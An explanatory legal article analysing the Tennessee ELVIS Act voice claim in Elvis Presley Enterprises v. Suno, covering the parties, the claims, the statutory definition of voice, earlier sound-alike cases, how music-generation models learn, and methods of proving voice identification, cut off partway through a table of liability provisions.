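# The ELVIS Act claim in Elvis Presley Enterprises v. Suno

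## The lawsuit, the parties and the Tennessee law

In *Elvis Presley Enterprises v. Suno*, the companies that hold the rights to Elvis Presley's name, image and music are suing Suno, the maker of an AI song generator. They filed the lawsuit on 6 November 2026 in the federal trial court for the Northern District of California. They allege that Suno copied hundreds of songs to train its models, and that it lets users produce new songs imitating the voice of Presley, who died in 1977, without permission from anyone who controls his identity. They base the voice claim mainly on a 2024 Tennessee law, the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act.

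No court has ruled on any of these allegations, as The Express Tribune's *Elvis Presley rights holders and Eminem’s publisher sue AI music generator Suno* (2026) noted the day after the filing. This account of the 51-page complaint relies on press reports. Two of the fuller ones, So's *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee’s ELVIS Act* (2026) and Henderson's *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (2026), draw partly on the same Courthouse News Service story, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent reports would provide.

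### The parties

Elvis Presley Enterprises, the lead plaintiff, is a unit of the licensing company Authentic Brands Group and controls the intellectual property of Presley's estate, as Costa reported in *Elvis Presley Enterprises Sues Suno Over Cloned Voice Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (2026). It is a company whose rights trace back to the estate, although headlines often say that the "estate" itself sued. Suno could make the company prove each step by which it acquired those rights. According to So, the wider group of plaintiffs consists of organisations and individuals who own, or exclusively control, Presley's name, image, likeness and copyrights. "The Elvis plaintiffs" below means Elvis Presley Enterprises and the co-plaintiffs who hold rights in Presley's identity or songs.

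The Raleigh plaintiffs, a group of music publishers whose best-known member is Raleigh Music Publishing, are suing alongside them. A music publisher owns or administers the copyright in a song's melody and words, and collects money when others record, perform or copy them. The Raleigh plaintiffs control the rights to hundreds of songs and gave the court their own three samples of alleged infringement by Suno. The press accounts don't mention them having a share in Presley's name or voice, so their interest in the case appears to be copyright alone. The same lawyers represent both groups. The lead lawyer, Richard Busch of the firm Adams & Reese, also brought suits against Suno and Anthropic for the publishers Reservoir Media and Round Hill Music, according to Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Elvis-Verwalter verklagen nun auch Suno*.

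Suno's product generates a complete song, with instruments and a sung vocal, from a user's written description of the style, mood or subject. The user can also add lyrics or upload audio. Suno's developers trained the underlying model on a large body of existing music, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it could generate convincing sound. The model produces new audio rather than playing back a stored recording. If a vocal from Suno resembles Presley's, it is therefore a simulated voice, meaning a sound that imitates an identifiable person's voice without being a recording of it.

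How the product treats the name "Elvis Presley" is already in dispute, and Suno's own descriptions seem inconsistent. Suno told the press, in a statement printed by Henderson, that it does not allow prompts for specific artists' names and songs, and that outside companies help it screen uploaded audio and lyrics for misuse. But in an earlier likeness suit by the country singer Jason Isbell and other musicians, Suno told the court that artists' names in prompts work as shorthand for a genre. A spokesperson has also said that current models convert such names into general descriptions of musical characteristics, as Houghton reported in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (2026). Refusing a name is different from accepting and translating it, but both descriptions could be true of different models or of different input fields on the same screen.

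The Elvis plaintiffs reject the shorthand account as "unequivocally false". According to Costa, they allege that as recently as October 2026 Suno produced an Elvis-like vocal from lyrics containing Elvis's name. The name in that example was in the lyrics box, where a block on names in the style description might not apply.

### Five claims, two subjects

So's summary of the complaint yields five legal claims. Two concern who Presley was and how he sounded. The other three concern songs.

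| Claim | Source of law | Alleged wrong | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELVIS Act | Tennessee statute | Unauthorised use of Presley's voice and likeness | Identity |
| Right of publicity at common law | Tennessee court decisions | Unauthorised commercial use of his identity | Identity |
| Copyright infringement | Federal statute | Copying of 859 works | Songs |
| Circumvention of copy protection | Federal statute | Bypassing technical barriers that guard copyrighted material | Songs |
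| Removal or alteration of rights information | Federal statute | Erasing or changing copyright management information | Songs |

The Elvis plaintiffs also sue under the common law, the rules that judges build up case by case, which gives them a fallback if the court reads the ELVIS Act narrowly. The 859 works cover both groups of plaintiffs. Most appear to be compositions rather than recordings, given the presence of music publishers and the songs that reporters name, among them "Can't Help Falling in Love", "Don't Be Cruel" and "All Shook Up".

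The last two claims in the table come from a 1998 federal law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and neither depends on what Suno's songs sound like. One concerns whether a company got the material by bypassing a protection such as a streaming service's encryption. The other concerns the information attached to a work, such as its title, its author's name and its terms of use.

The copyright and identity claims rest on different law, so a court could decide them differently. Suno has argued in earlier cases that its training is fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. If a judge agreed, that could resolve much of the dispute about songs, but it would not by itself defeat the claim about Presley's voice, because fair use is a defence to copyright infringement and the ELVIS Act is not a copyright statute. Suno could also defeat both identity claims and still face a copyright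 trial over 859 works.

Commentators disagree somewhat about how the identity claims work. In *Elvis Presley Enterprises Takes Suno to Court Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act*, Vermeer (2026) contrasts them with the claims in the Isbell suit. According to Vermeer, the Isbell plaintiffs argue that Suno has encoded an artist's identity in its model, where a user can call it up by name, while the Elvis plaintiffs make the narrower argument that particular songs, which a court can play, imitate Presley. The complaint comes with nearly 50 recorded examples, which fits this reading. But Busch also writes in the complaint that Presley's identity "was stolen and is stored on servers", which is close to the Isbell theory, and Schwarzkopp reports the allegation that Suno exploits that identity whenever a user names Presley in making a song. The plaintiffs seem to have pleaded both theories and used their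 evidence to support the one about particular songs.

The plaintiffs are asking for damages, an order against further infringement, the destruction of unauthorised copies (including those in datasets), and a full record of the training data.

### What the right of publicity protects

The right of publicity is the right to control the commercial use of a person's identity. In the United States it comes from state law, which can be a statute, the common law or, as in Tennessee, both. According to Complete Music Update (2026), the right usually covers a person's name, image, likeness and voice. FindLaw adds "other identifying aspects of their persona". The exact list varies by state, which matters here because Tennessee's statute did not mention voice until 2024.

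If a drinks company buys a photograph of a singer, along with the copyright in it, and puts the picture on a billboard, the company does not infringe copyright. It still needs the singer's consent to use their face to sell drinks, even if the picture is accurate and flattering, because it would otherwise be taking the commercial value of the singer's identity without permission.

A single piece of recorded music can involve several such rights. Hugo Peretti, Luigi Creatore and George David Weiss wrote "Can't Help Falling in Love", and the copyright in the composition covers their melody and words. Presley recorded the song in 1961, and a separate right covers that particular recording. (For recordings made before 1972, this is technically a special federal protection that Congress created in 2018, which works much like copyright.) Crowell & Moring's *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges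 to AI Music Suits* gives these separate rights as one reason why music cases involve more rights holders than cases about books. It also notes that anyone may record a cover version of a song under a compulsory licence, which the law grants on set terms without requiring the owner's consent.

Neither of those rights covers Presley's voice itself. Federal copyright law allows a person to make a new recording that imitates the sounds of an old one, as long as the new sounds are made independently. A studio singer could perform a newly written song exactly as Presley would have sung it without infringing any right in a Presley recording. The right of publicity is the obvious tool against that singer's employer, because it attaches to the person being imitated, whatever the song. The Elvis plaintiffs need it because a Suno track with new words, a new tune and a Presley-like vocal may contain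 no protected part of any Presley song.

A copyright licence may not settle the matter. Suno settled with Warner Music Group in November 2025 and took a licence from it. Houghton reports Suno's claim that its v6 model, released in September 2026, was trained only on licensed music supplied by partners such as Warner, BMG and Believe. But according to Complete Music Update, musicians often do not own the copyright in their recordings, so a label can license a recording that the singer does not control. The Isbell plaintiffs argue that such a licence does not include a right to the singer's identity, and they cite Suno's deal with Warner as evidence. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*, that deal gives participating artists and songwriters control over whether new AI music uses their names and voices. The plaintiffs' inference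 is reasonable, because parties do not usually negotiate separately over rights that a recording licence already includes.

A trademark is a sign, such as a brand name, that identifies where goods or services come from. Trademark infringement usually involves confusion about that source or about who endorses the product, but the right of publicity requires no confusion. A track openly labelled as an AI imitation of Presley might deceive nobody and still make commercial use of his identity. Plaintiffs can plead both rights together. When the estate of the country singer Johnny Cash sued Coca-Cola in November 2025 over a singer who sounded like Cash in a commercial, it relied on both the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, and Tennessee's publicity law, as Varona reported in *Johnny Cash's Estate Sues Coca-Cola Over Soundalike Ad* (2025). The press accounts of the Elvis complaint list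 no trademark claim. Some living performers, including Taylor Swift and Lionel Richie, have tried to register trademarks on their voices, though Vermeer cites unnamed experts who see serious obstacles.

Congress has passed no general right of publicity. The NO FAKES Act, a bill that would ban unauthorised digital replicas of a person's voice or visual likeness, had failed to pass after three years of attempts when Vermeer wrote in November 2026. Plaintiffs therefore have to rely on the laws of individual states. Isbell and the others invoke the laws of fourteen states and Puerto Rico. The Elvis plaintiffs base their identity claims on Tennessee law alone, in a Californian court.

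### How Tennessee came to protect voices

The ELVIS Act amended the Personal Rights Protection Act of 1984, which also came about because of Presley. After he died, his estate and its licensees fought in court over who could sell souvenirs bearing his image. In 1980 a federal appeals court, in a dispute over Presley statuettes, concluded that under Tennessee law the right of publicity ended when the person died. The 1984 statute instead made a person's rights in name, photograph and likeness a form of property that could pass to heirs. Lawyers call this a postmortem right, meaning a right of publicity that survives the person's death and passes to heirs or buyers.

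Tennessee's earlier law protected a person's name, photograph and likeness, but not their voice. Few people had reason to complain while imitating a famous singer took a skilled impersonator and a studio, but voice-cloning software made imitation cheap. In April 2023 an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI-generated vocals imitating the rapper Drake and the singer the Weeknd, and it drew a large audience before streaming services took it down. Because the song itself was original, the music industry saw in it the problem described above: someone could imitate a singer's sound without copying the singer's recordings. Musicians and record companies in Tennessee, whose capital, Nashville, is a centre of the recording business, pressed for a change in the law.

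The Tennessee House passed the bill 93 to 0 and the Senate passed it 30 to 0, according to *The ELVIS Act*, an article from a student organisation at Chicago-Kent College of Law. Governor Bill Lee signed it on 21 March 2024, and it took effect on 1 July 2024.

The Act's main change was to add voice, real or simulated, to the protected list. Under what this account calls the tool provision, it also extended liability beyond the person who uses the voice to suppliers of certain technology that produces voices or likenesses. Because legislators amended the old statute instead of writing a new one, voice came under existing rules that treated identity as property and let rights in it continue after death. Presley died in 1977, so the company that holds his rights could hardly bring this claim without those rules.

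Courts do not usually apply a statute like the ELVIS Act to conduct from before it took effect, so for any Suno songs from before July 2024, Elvis Presley Enterprises would probably have to rely on the common-law claim. The October 2026 example came after the Act took effect.

AI prompted the Act, but the Act's protection of voice is not limited to AI. The Cash estate's suit, for example, concerns a Coca-Cola commercial sung by a human. *Johnny Cash's Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports the estate's allegation that an advertising agency hired a Johnny Cash tribute singer to make the commercial sound as much like Cash as possible. That case is simpler than the Elvis one because one company allegedly set out to imitate one man in one advertisement. Suno, by contrast, sells a general-purpose song generator to the public, and its users choose what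 to ask for. Costa calls the Elvis suit one of the first major cases under the Act, and it is much closer than the Cash suit to what legislators had in mind.

### Where the case stands

Press coverage through November 2026 does not mention a formal answer from Suno, an assigned judge or an amended complaint in the Elvis case. Such steps appear first on the court's docket, so their absence from the press is only weak evidence that they haven't happened. A judge has probably been assigned, since federal courts routinely assign one to every new case. A lack of response from Suno would also mean little at this stage, because a defendant in federal court normally has 21 days to respond after formally receiving the complaint, or 60 days from the plaintiff's request if it agrees to waive formal delivery.

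Suno told reporters that its product exists to help people make new and original music, "not to trade on anyone's name or likeness". Its first substantial step in court may well be a motion to dismiss, a request to end a claim early because it fails in law even if the alleged facts are true.

Suno has already filed such a motion in the Isbell case. Isbell, David Lowery and two other plaintiffs sued in Boston in August 2026. On 24 November they filed an amended complaint with sixteen more plaintiffs, and the next day Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion. Houghton presents this as the judge keeping the case alive, but also reports that Kelley denied the motion in light of the new filing. An amended complaint replaces the original, so a motion against the original becomes moot and Suno can file again. The order therefore gives the Elvis plaintiffs no ruling on whether an AI song generator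 can violate anyone's right of publicity.

Two other suits share lawyers with this one. On the same day, Eight Mile Style, which controls the publishing rights to much of Eminem's catalogue, sued Suno separately for copyright infringement. Its amended complaint accuses Suno of stealing the rapper's voice and likeness but makes no separate claim over either, according to *Eight Mile Style Adds 108 Tracks to Suno Suit, Calls Denials 'False'* (Klein, 2026). Two weeks before the Suno suits, on 23 October, Presley rights holders sued Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, for copyright infringement, alleging that it trained on 274 Presley songs without permission. *Elvis Presley Rightsholders Sue Anthropic for Training on 274 Songs Without Permission* (Kreps, 2026) put the demand at roughly $41 million.

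## When a synthetic voice counts as Elvis Presley's voice

To win the voice claim, the Elvis plaintiffs must show that songs from Suno contain Presley's voice as Tennessee law defines it. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024) defines a voice as "a sound in a medium" that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a ...", whether it is the person's actual voice or a simulation. No court appears to have interpreted this definition, so any reading has to rest on the wording, older cases about imitated singers, and some guesswork about what a judge would find sensible.

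### The wording

The plaintiffs should easily meet the requirement of "a sound in a medium", since Suno delivers audio files. The definition does not refer to AI, so a recording by a human mimic also fits it.

"Readily identifiable" is harder, because the legislators did not specify who must be able to identify the voice. A Presley collector might recognise him from two seconds of humming, while a teenager who knows him only from a film might not. The word "readily" suggests an ordinary listener without special equipment or training. Under California's publicity statute, a person in a photograph is readily identifiable if someone looking with the naked eye can reasonably work out who it is. Tennessee's statute has no such definition, but a judge could adapt California's test to sound and ask whether someone who knows Presley's singing would recognise it unaided.

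The definition requires the sound itself to be identifiable. Suno can reasonably argue that a court should therefore ignore clues to Presley that are not in the voice, such as lyrics about Graceland or a hound dog.

Judges try to give each phrase in a statute its own meaning, even one like "attributable to a particular individual" that seems to repeat the previous requirement. The phrase might mean that the sound has to point to one person rather than to a class of similar singers. Or it might mean that listeners have to believe that Presley sang the performance.

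The plaintiffs would struggle if a court required listeners to believe that they were hearing Presley himself. Most people know that he is dead, and the complaint, in a passage that Vermeer quotes, describes the exhibits as "NOT examples of Elvis Presley singing". But that requirement is hard to reconcile with the Act's coverage of simulations. Visitors to a wax museum recognise the figure of Presley without thinking that he is in the room, and a simulated voice can be attributable to him in the same way. It seems better to read the Act as requiring that the sound point to one person, though Suno could still dispute whether it does.

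Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Redline Elvis Act* (2024), which sets out the amended statute, shows that the Act defines an "individual" as a human being "living or dead", so Presley's death does not take his voice outside the definition. The Act defines "likeness" as the commercial use of a person's image. The plaintiffs plead voice and likeness together, but a sound recording contains no image. If a court decided that a track did not contain Presley's voice, they probably could not win the statutory claim by arguing that the same sound was his likeness.

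### The exhibits and the filter

The plaintiffs' main evidence is the set of nearly 50 recorded examples. According to Henderson, they told the court that these infringe both Presley's likeness and their copyrights. If Suno's product performs something close to "All Shook Up", that helps the copyright claim, but it is weaker evidence for the voice claim, because listeners who say the singer is Elvis may be recognising the song. The most useful exhibit for the voice claim would be a new song, with no mention of Presley, that listeners still think he is singing.

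Vermeer reports that the exhibits include videos of the platform producing the songs, which should make it hard for Suno to deny where they came from. The plaintiffs also allege that there are "hundreds to thousands more like it". Fifty chosen examples can't establish that, because anyone who generates enough songs and keeps only the best can assemble an impressive set. The selection matters less when applying the definition of voice, since a court can listen to each track and decide whether it qualifies.

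In the complaint, the plaintiffs also describe Presley's rich timbre, warm and velvety resonance and finely judged vibrato, according to 송 (2026), *엘비스 측 “수노 이름 차단은 명백한 허위”…가사에 이름만 넣어도 목소리 복제된다*, a Korean report that draws on Billboard. They add that he could change his technique and delivery within a song and across genres, and that this became a signature recognised worldwide.

A listener can hear timbre, resonance and vibrato in a recording, but versatility is a skill, and Suno can argue that a skill isn't "a sound". Versatility also makes Presley's voice harder to define. On his first records, in 1954, he sang in a lighter, higher voice than he used on stage in Las Vegas in the 1970s. The plaintiffs might do better to compare each exhibit with recordings from one period than to rely on a general description of his voice across his whole career.

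In the October 2026 example, the plaintiffs say that lyrics containing Presley's name were enough to produce his voice, Costa reported. According to 송, Busch also writes that entering a musician's name in Suno's "Create" feature yields songs that reproduce identifiable features of that musician's voice. Suno answers that it blocks artists' names and that its models do not copy real voices. The Elvis plaintiffs and the musicians in the Isbell suit both allege that the filters fail.

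Evidence about Suno's filter for artists' names is more useful for deciding what Suno knew, and whether Suno or its users are responsible for an output, than for deciding whether the output contains Presley's voice. A track that people readily identify as Presley would contain his voice whatever the user typed, even if the filter caught every artist's name. If the filter let his name through every time, that wouldn't prove that the resulting vocal sounds like him.

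### How a music model learns to imitate a singer

Suno has not published the full design of its models, but researchers have described similar systems in detail. For example, *Jukebox* (2020), by Prafulla Dhariwal and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model trained on 1.2 million songs, along with their lyrics and labels for artist and genre. OpenAI's published samples included a rock song "in the style of Elvis Presley" with new lyrics.

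Jukebox's training began with a network that learned to compress recordings by cutting them into very short slices and replacing each slice with one of 2,048 codes. At the coarsest level, a second of music became about 344 codes. Each code represents a short piece of sound, with voice and instruments mixed together, rather than a note or a word.

A second network then learned to predict the codes in order. Call the code at position *t* in a recording *z*ₜ, and call the accompanying text *c*. The training procedure adjusts the network's parameters, which are the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to make this sum as large as possible:

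Σₜ log *p*(*z*ₜ | *z*₁, …, *z*ₜ₋₁, *c*)

Here *p* is the probability that the network assigns to the code that actually comes next, given the earlier codes and the text. When *p* is low, the procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to raise it.

Training links text to vocal sound. Suppose several hundred recordings carry the label "Elvis Presley". Their tunes and words differ, but they share certain vowels, a certain resonance and a tendency to slide up to a note. The network predicts these recordings better if the label makes audio codes with those features more likely, so training adjusts the parameters in that direction, without anyone having to define a baritone or mark where the vibrato starts.

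To make a new song, the system starts from the user's text, picks a code at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. A decoder then turns the codes back into audio. Because the choices are random, the same text gives a different song each time. Many newer systems use diffusion instead. They start with random noise and remove it in small steps, guided by the text. They still learn the connection between words and sound from paired examples.

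A model of this kind does not need to hold a separate copy of anyone's voice. Jukebox had a short list of numbers for each artist, but those numbers did nothing without the much larger network that all the artists shared. A singer's sound is a mixture of features (pitch range, resonance, breathiness, vibrato, pronunciation) that the model learned from many singers, much as a printer makes orange by mixing inks it also uses for other colours.

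Models can also memorise parts of their training data, especially material that appears many times, and record companies have reissued Presley's songs repeatedly. So the lack of a separate "Elvis file" would not show that a model holds no copied music. Whether it does matters for the copyright claims but not for the definition of voice, which depends only on the sound produced. The plaintiffs' statement about an identity stored on servers may be persuasive, but they don't need it to be literally true.

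The allegation about lyrics is a little odd on this account. Presley seldom sang his own name, and most songs that mention him are by other people, so a model that had learned only which voices go with which lyrics would be unlikely to produce his voice in response to the word "Elvis". It seems more likely that the system processes lyrics and style descriptions in a shared way, so that the name has similar associations wherever the user types it. This is an inference from the general design of such systems, and Suno's engineers could confirm or refute it when the two sides exchange evidence.

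Suno says it trained its v6 model on licensed data, but that would not rule out imitation either. Sony Music, which owns Presley's best-known recordings, was presumably not one of the licensors, since it filed an updated complaint against Suno in September 2026, as Vermeer notes. But many singers have recorded Presley's songs in something like his voice, and a model could learn the sound from those recordings. If v6 made the October example, the plaintiffs could therefore be right about the voice even if the training data was licensed.

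### Separating a voice from a style

People use "voice" loosely, and linguists have trouble defining it too. For this case, it helps to separate four things that a listener hears at once: timbre, manner, style and genre. Timbre is the characteristic tone produced by a singer's vocal folds and the shape of the throat and mouth. Manner is what the singer does with that tone, such as where he breathes, how he bends a note and which syllables he swallows. Style covers wider musical choices, such as the arrangement and the mood. Genre is what a group of musicians have in common. Rockabilly, the mix of country and rhythm and blues that Presley recorded in the 1950s, has slapped bass and heavy echo whoever is singing.

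Suno has an interest in treating an artist's style and voice as the same thing. According to 송, it told the court in the Isbell suit that it is lawful to ask for a song in the style of a particular artist. That may well be correct about style, but it does not answer the claim if the resulting song also has the artist's voice.

It is harder to decide whether Presley's manner of singing counts as part of his voice. The Act protects a sound whether or not it comes from a person's body, and Presley's gulps and slides are sounds. They may do as much as his timbre to make people think of him, so a court could count them as part of what makes the voice identifiable. But other singers took up the same mannerisms long ago, and if these were enough on their own, many rockabilly singers of the 1950s would be using Presley's voice. It is probably sensible to treat manner as evidence of identity when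 it comes with the right timbre, and to give it little weight alone.

Two older cases involve a similar problem. In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, wanted the singer Bette Midler for a car commercial, but her manager refused. The agency hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's former backing singers, and told her to sound as much as possible like Midler's recording of "Do You Want to Dance". The agency had permission to use the song, and it did not use Midler's name or picture. People who heard the commercial told both women that it sounded exactly like Midler.

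In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that Midler could sue even though copyright law permits sound-alike recordings. It ruled that, under California law, a company commits a wrong when it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. The court said it was not condemning every imitation of a voice in advertising.

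*Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992) is more useful for distinguishing a voice from a style. Tom Waits, who has a gravelly voice and a policy of not doing commercials, sued over a radio advertisement for Doritos. The advertising agency had hired Stephen Carter, a musician who had performed Waits's songs for years. On appeal, the defendants argued that the jury might have punished them for copying Waits's style. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because the trial judge had told jurors that it was "not enough that they were reminded of" Waits, and that the imitation had to be good enough for people familiar with him to believe he was the performer.

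A jury with that instruction could easily find for Suno. Many tracks might remind people of Presley, but few listeners would believe that he had made a new record. The Tennessee definition is better for plaintiffs if the reading given above is right and a recognisable simulation counts even when nobody is fooled. It also doesn't require the voice to be famous or to belong to a professional, though Presley would meet both requirements.

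Both rulings applied California common law. A judge in San Francisco or San Jose will know them well and may borrow their reasoning, but they do not settle what Tennessee's legislators meant.

### The Johnny Cash case ends without an answer

The Cash estate's suit against Coca-Cola might have led to a ruling on the definition itself. It concerned "Go the Distance", a commercial that began airing in August 2025 during college football games and featured the voice of Shawn Barker, a professional Cash tribute performer. The Cash trust repeated the statutory test almost word for word, alleging that the singing was "readily identifiable and attributable to Johnny Cash", as Music Business Worldwide's *Johnny Cash estate hits Coca-Cola with ELVIS Act lawsuit over sound-alike singer* reported. It also alleged that the commercial had confused some consumers and that Barker's only talent as a singer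 was imitating Cash.

American Songwriter's *Coca-Cola Denies Claims in Johnny Cash Estate Lawsuit* reports that the trust did not accuse Coca-Cola of using AI, so the case would have tested the definition without arguments about training data or prompts.

In its answer to the complaint, dated 8 May 2026, Coca-Cola (2026) admitted most of the background, including that the voice was not Cash's, that someone had hired a vocalist for the commercial, and that he had sung an original composition. It also admitted that the singer appeared to have a website with the wording the trust quoted. But it denied that he was a "sound-alike" and pleaded that it lacked knowledge of what consumers believed. That left the jury little to decide except identifiability, meaning whether this man, singing this song, sounded like Johnny Cash or just like a deep-voiced country singer.

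In early December 2026, the Johnny Cash trust and Coca-Cola agreed to dismiss their case with prejudice, so no jury will decide the claim and the trust cannot bring it again. *Johnny Cash Estate Reaches Final Verdict With Coca-Cola in Vocal Impersonation Lawsuit* (Callahan, 2026) reported the filing, but the "final verdict" in its headline is a settlement. The terms are secret, and nobody outside the case knows whether Coca-Cola paid anything (Fabretti, 2026, *Johnny Cash*). The settlement is poor evidence of the claim's strength because companies settle both weak and strong cases, and Coca-Cola has its own reasons to avoid a long fight with a country legend's family.

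Vermeer describes the ELVIS Act as a law "tested in court", which overstates its history if the test was the Cash case. The Elvis plaintiffs may be asking a court for the first real interpretation of "voice". Coca-Cola's Nashville lawyers in the Cash case came from Adams & Reese, which now represents the Elvis plaintiffs, so the firm knows the opposing arguments.

### Three test cases

If an Elvis impersonator records a new song and most listeners identify the voice as Presley's within a few bars, the recording appears to contain Presley's voice under the Act, because it is a simulation that people can readily identify. If he sings the song live at a wedding, his lawyer could argue that there is no "sound in a medium", although a court might reject that argument. Meeting the definition alone does not make him liable, because the Act has separate conditions for liability and exceptions for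 protected speech.

Lawsuits over tribute acts tend to end before a court decides the difficult questions. In March 2026, a Michael Jackson tribute act and companies belonging to his estate agreed to drop a suit in Nevada, leaving complicated rights questions unresolved, according to Bloomberg Law's *Michael Jackson Rights Lawsuit Between Estate, Tribute Act Ends* (2026). Presley's own estate got a little further in 1981 against a stage production called The Big El Show. A federal judge in New Jersey thought the estate was likely to win on the right of publicity, but declined to stop the show on that ground because the estate had not shown enough harm.

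Some people sound like Presley without trying to. Jimmy Ellis, a singer from Alabama, had a natural voice so close to Presley's that from the late 1970s Sun Records put him in a mask and sold his records under the name Orion. The Tennessee statute gives every individual a property right in his or her own voice, and that would have included Ellis. A court would have to decide whether such a sound is attributable to Presley, to Ellis or to both. The statute's phrase "a particular individual" suggests that the court should pick one, and it would be harsh to pick Presley when Ellis was only using his natural voice. Suno can't make this argument because its model has no natural voice of its own.

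A generic rockabilly baritone should fall outside the definition, as when a user asks for a song that sounds like 1956 and gets a deep male voice, a lot of echo and a slapped bass. A great many men share the baritone range, and even the phrase "distinctive bass-baritone" in the Cash complaint, which Varona quotes, relies mostly on the word "distinctive" to identify a particular singer. A listener might mention Presley because he is the only singer of the period that the listener can name. Listeners have also mistaken real singers for Presley. When Conway Twitty released "It's Only Make Believe" in 1958, many people took it for a Presley record, though Twitty went on to a long career with a voice now recognized as his own.

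If Presley's recordings and imitations of them make up a large share of the rockabilly in a model's training data, its generic rockabilly baritone will tend to sound like him, whether or not anyone typed his name. So neither the wording of the prompt nor the user's lack of intent can settle whether a track uses his voice, and someone has to listen to it. There may be many such tracks. AEI's *Generative AI Soundalikes and Publicity Rights* cites a prediction by the advocacy group Public Knowledge that generative AI will lead to more violations and more enforcement because it makes borrowing a persona much cheaper.

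The easiest of the three is a song whose lyrics name Elvis but whose singer sounds nothing like him. Marc Cohn's "Walking in Memphis" (1991) mentions Presley, but Cohn sings it in his own voice. Similarly, a Suno track with a soprano singing about Presley and Graceland uses his name but not his voice. The Act also protects names, but its provision about making material available to the public covers only "voice or likeness". The plaintiffs would have to show that the use of the name falls under the narrower provision on advertising and selling, or rely on the common law.

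### Proving that people hear Presley

A survey could test whether ordinary people recognize a voice, much as lawyers in trademark cases commission surveys to measure confusion. For a Suno track, surveyors would recruit people who know Presley's singing and play them the track without its title. They would then ask an open question such as "Who, if anyone, does this singer sound like?", because "Is this Elvis Presley?" would suggest the answer.

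The survey would also need a control group, who hear the same song and backing with a different male voice. If, hypothetically, 70% of people who heard the Suno vocal named Presley and 25% of the control group did too, the vocal would explain the difference of 45 percentage points. The 25% would be reacting to the echo, the tune or the period. There is no established percentage at which a voice becomes "readily identifiable", so the two sides would argue about that too.

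The wording of the survey question would depend on how the court reads the statute. If it is enough that listeners recognize the voice, the survey should ask whom the singer sounds like. If the court requires something closer to the *Waits* instruction, the survey should ask who the singer is, and the percentage favoring the plaintiffs would presumably be lower.

The October 2026 example is poorly suited to such a survey because listeners who hear the word "Elvis" in the lyrics may name Presley for that reason alone. The plaintiffs would need to mask the name or use passages without it.

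Published listening studies offer some general support for the idea that software can reproduce a recognisable vocal identity. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid cloned the speech of 220 people and played pairs of clips to listeners. The listeners judged a clone to be the same person as the real speaker about 80% of the time. When they heard a single clip, they correctly identified AI voices as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. The study used speech from people who were not famous and software designed to clone a given voice. In the paired test, listeners could also compare the two clips directly, whereas someone who hears a Presley-like song has to compare it with a memory.

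A larger study used music but did not test whether listeners recognised a particular singer. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos published a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, who heard three tracks and tried to say which were entirely AI-generated. Deezer reported that 97% could not tell. Whether a vocal sounds human is a separate question from whose voice it sounds like, because a vocal can sound completely human without resembling anyone in particular, and a crude, metallic imitation of Presley can still be unmistakable.

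Expert witnesses could explain what the listeners are hearing. A phonetician, who studies the sounds of speech, could measure the vibrato's speed and width and the resonances that distinguish one person's vowels from another's. A musicologist could compare phrasing. But their usual methods need some adjustment. In a criminal case, an expert in voice comparison typically weighs how probable the evidence is if two recordings come from the same person against how probable it is if they come from different people. Everyone in this case agrees that Presley did not sing the tracks, so the expert has to explain how close the resemblance is, and whether it is to Presley or to rockabilly singers in general.

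Speaker-recognition software can put a number on the resemblance. The software converts each recording into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that recordings of the same person usually end up close together. For embeddings **a** and **b**, the usual score is their cosine similarity:

*s* = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction and falls as they diverge. An analyst would separate the vocal from the instruments, then compare it with genuine Presley recordings.

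A similarity score of 0.7, for example, would mean very little by itself. It has to be compared with the scores that Twitty, Ellis, a few tribute artists and some unrelated baritones get against the same Presley recordings, and with the scores that Presley's own recordings get against one another. If a Suno vocal scores about as high as the genuine Presley tracks and well above the other singers, that is decent evidence that the voice is identifiable as Presley's in particular. A score closer to those of the other baritones would make Suno's argument about genre more plausible.

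Much of the software that identifies voices was built for speech, and singing can mislead it by stretching vowels and varying pitch. Bernardo Torres, Stefan Lattner and Gaël Richard found in *Singer Identity Representation Learning using Self-Supervised Techniques* (2023) that models trained on isolated vocals did better on singing than models built for verifying speakers. With old recordings, the software may also respond to the sound of 1950s microphones and echo, which Suno's product can imitate without imitating Presley's voice.

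The scores might be most useful in an experiment on Suno's own system. With access to the model, an analyst could generate a few hundred songs from otherwise identical requests, half with Presley's name in the lyrics and half with another name of the same length. If the songs with his name consistently scored closer to his voice, it would be hard to argue that the name works only as shorthand for a genre. The analyst would still have to play the songs to people, because a machine can detect a resemblance that no ordinary listener would notice, and the Act protects a voice only if it is "readily" identifiable.

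## Whether Suno or its users are responsible

If a court finds that a song from Suno contains Presley's voice, it still has to decide who is legally responsible. The user requested the song, and Suno's model generated the vocals. Both could be liable for the same track, because Tennessee's ELVIS Act allows a lawsuit against anyone who meets the conditions of one of its liability provisions.

The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2091* (2024), which Governor Lee signed, puts three such provisions in section 47-25-1105 of the Tennessee Code. For short, they are the use provision, the publication provision and the tool provision.

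| Provision | What the defendant must do | Further condition | What the defendant must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use, (a)(1) | Use, or infringe on the use of, a person's name, photograph, voice or likeness, in any medium, in a manner directed to someone else, without prior consent | The purpose must be advertising goods or services, fundraising, or soliciting donations or purchases | The defendant must act "knowingly" |
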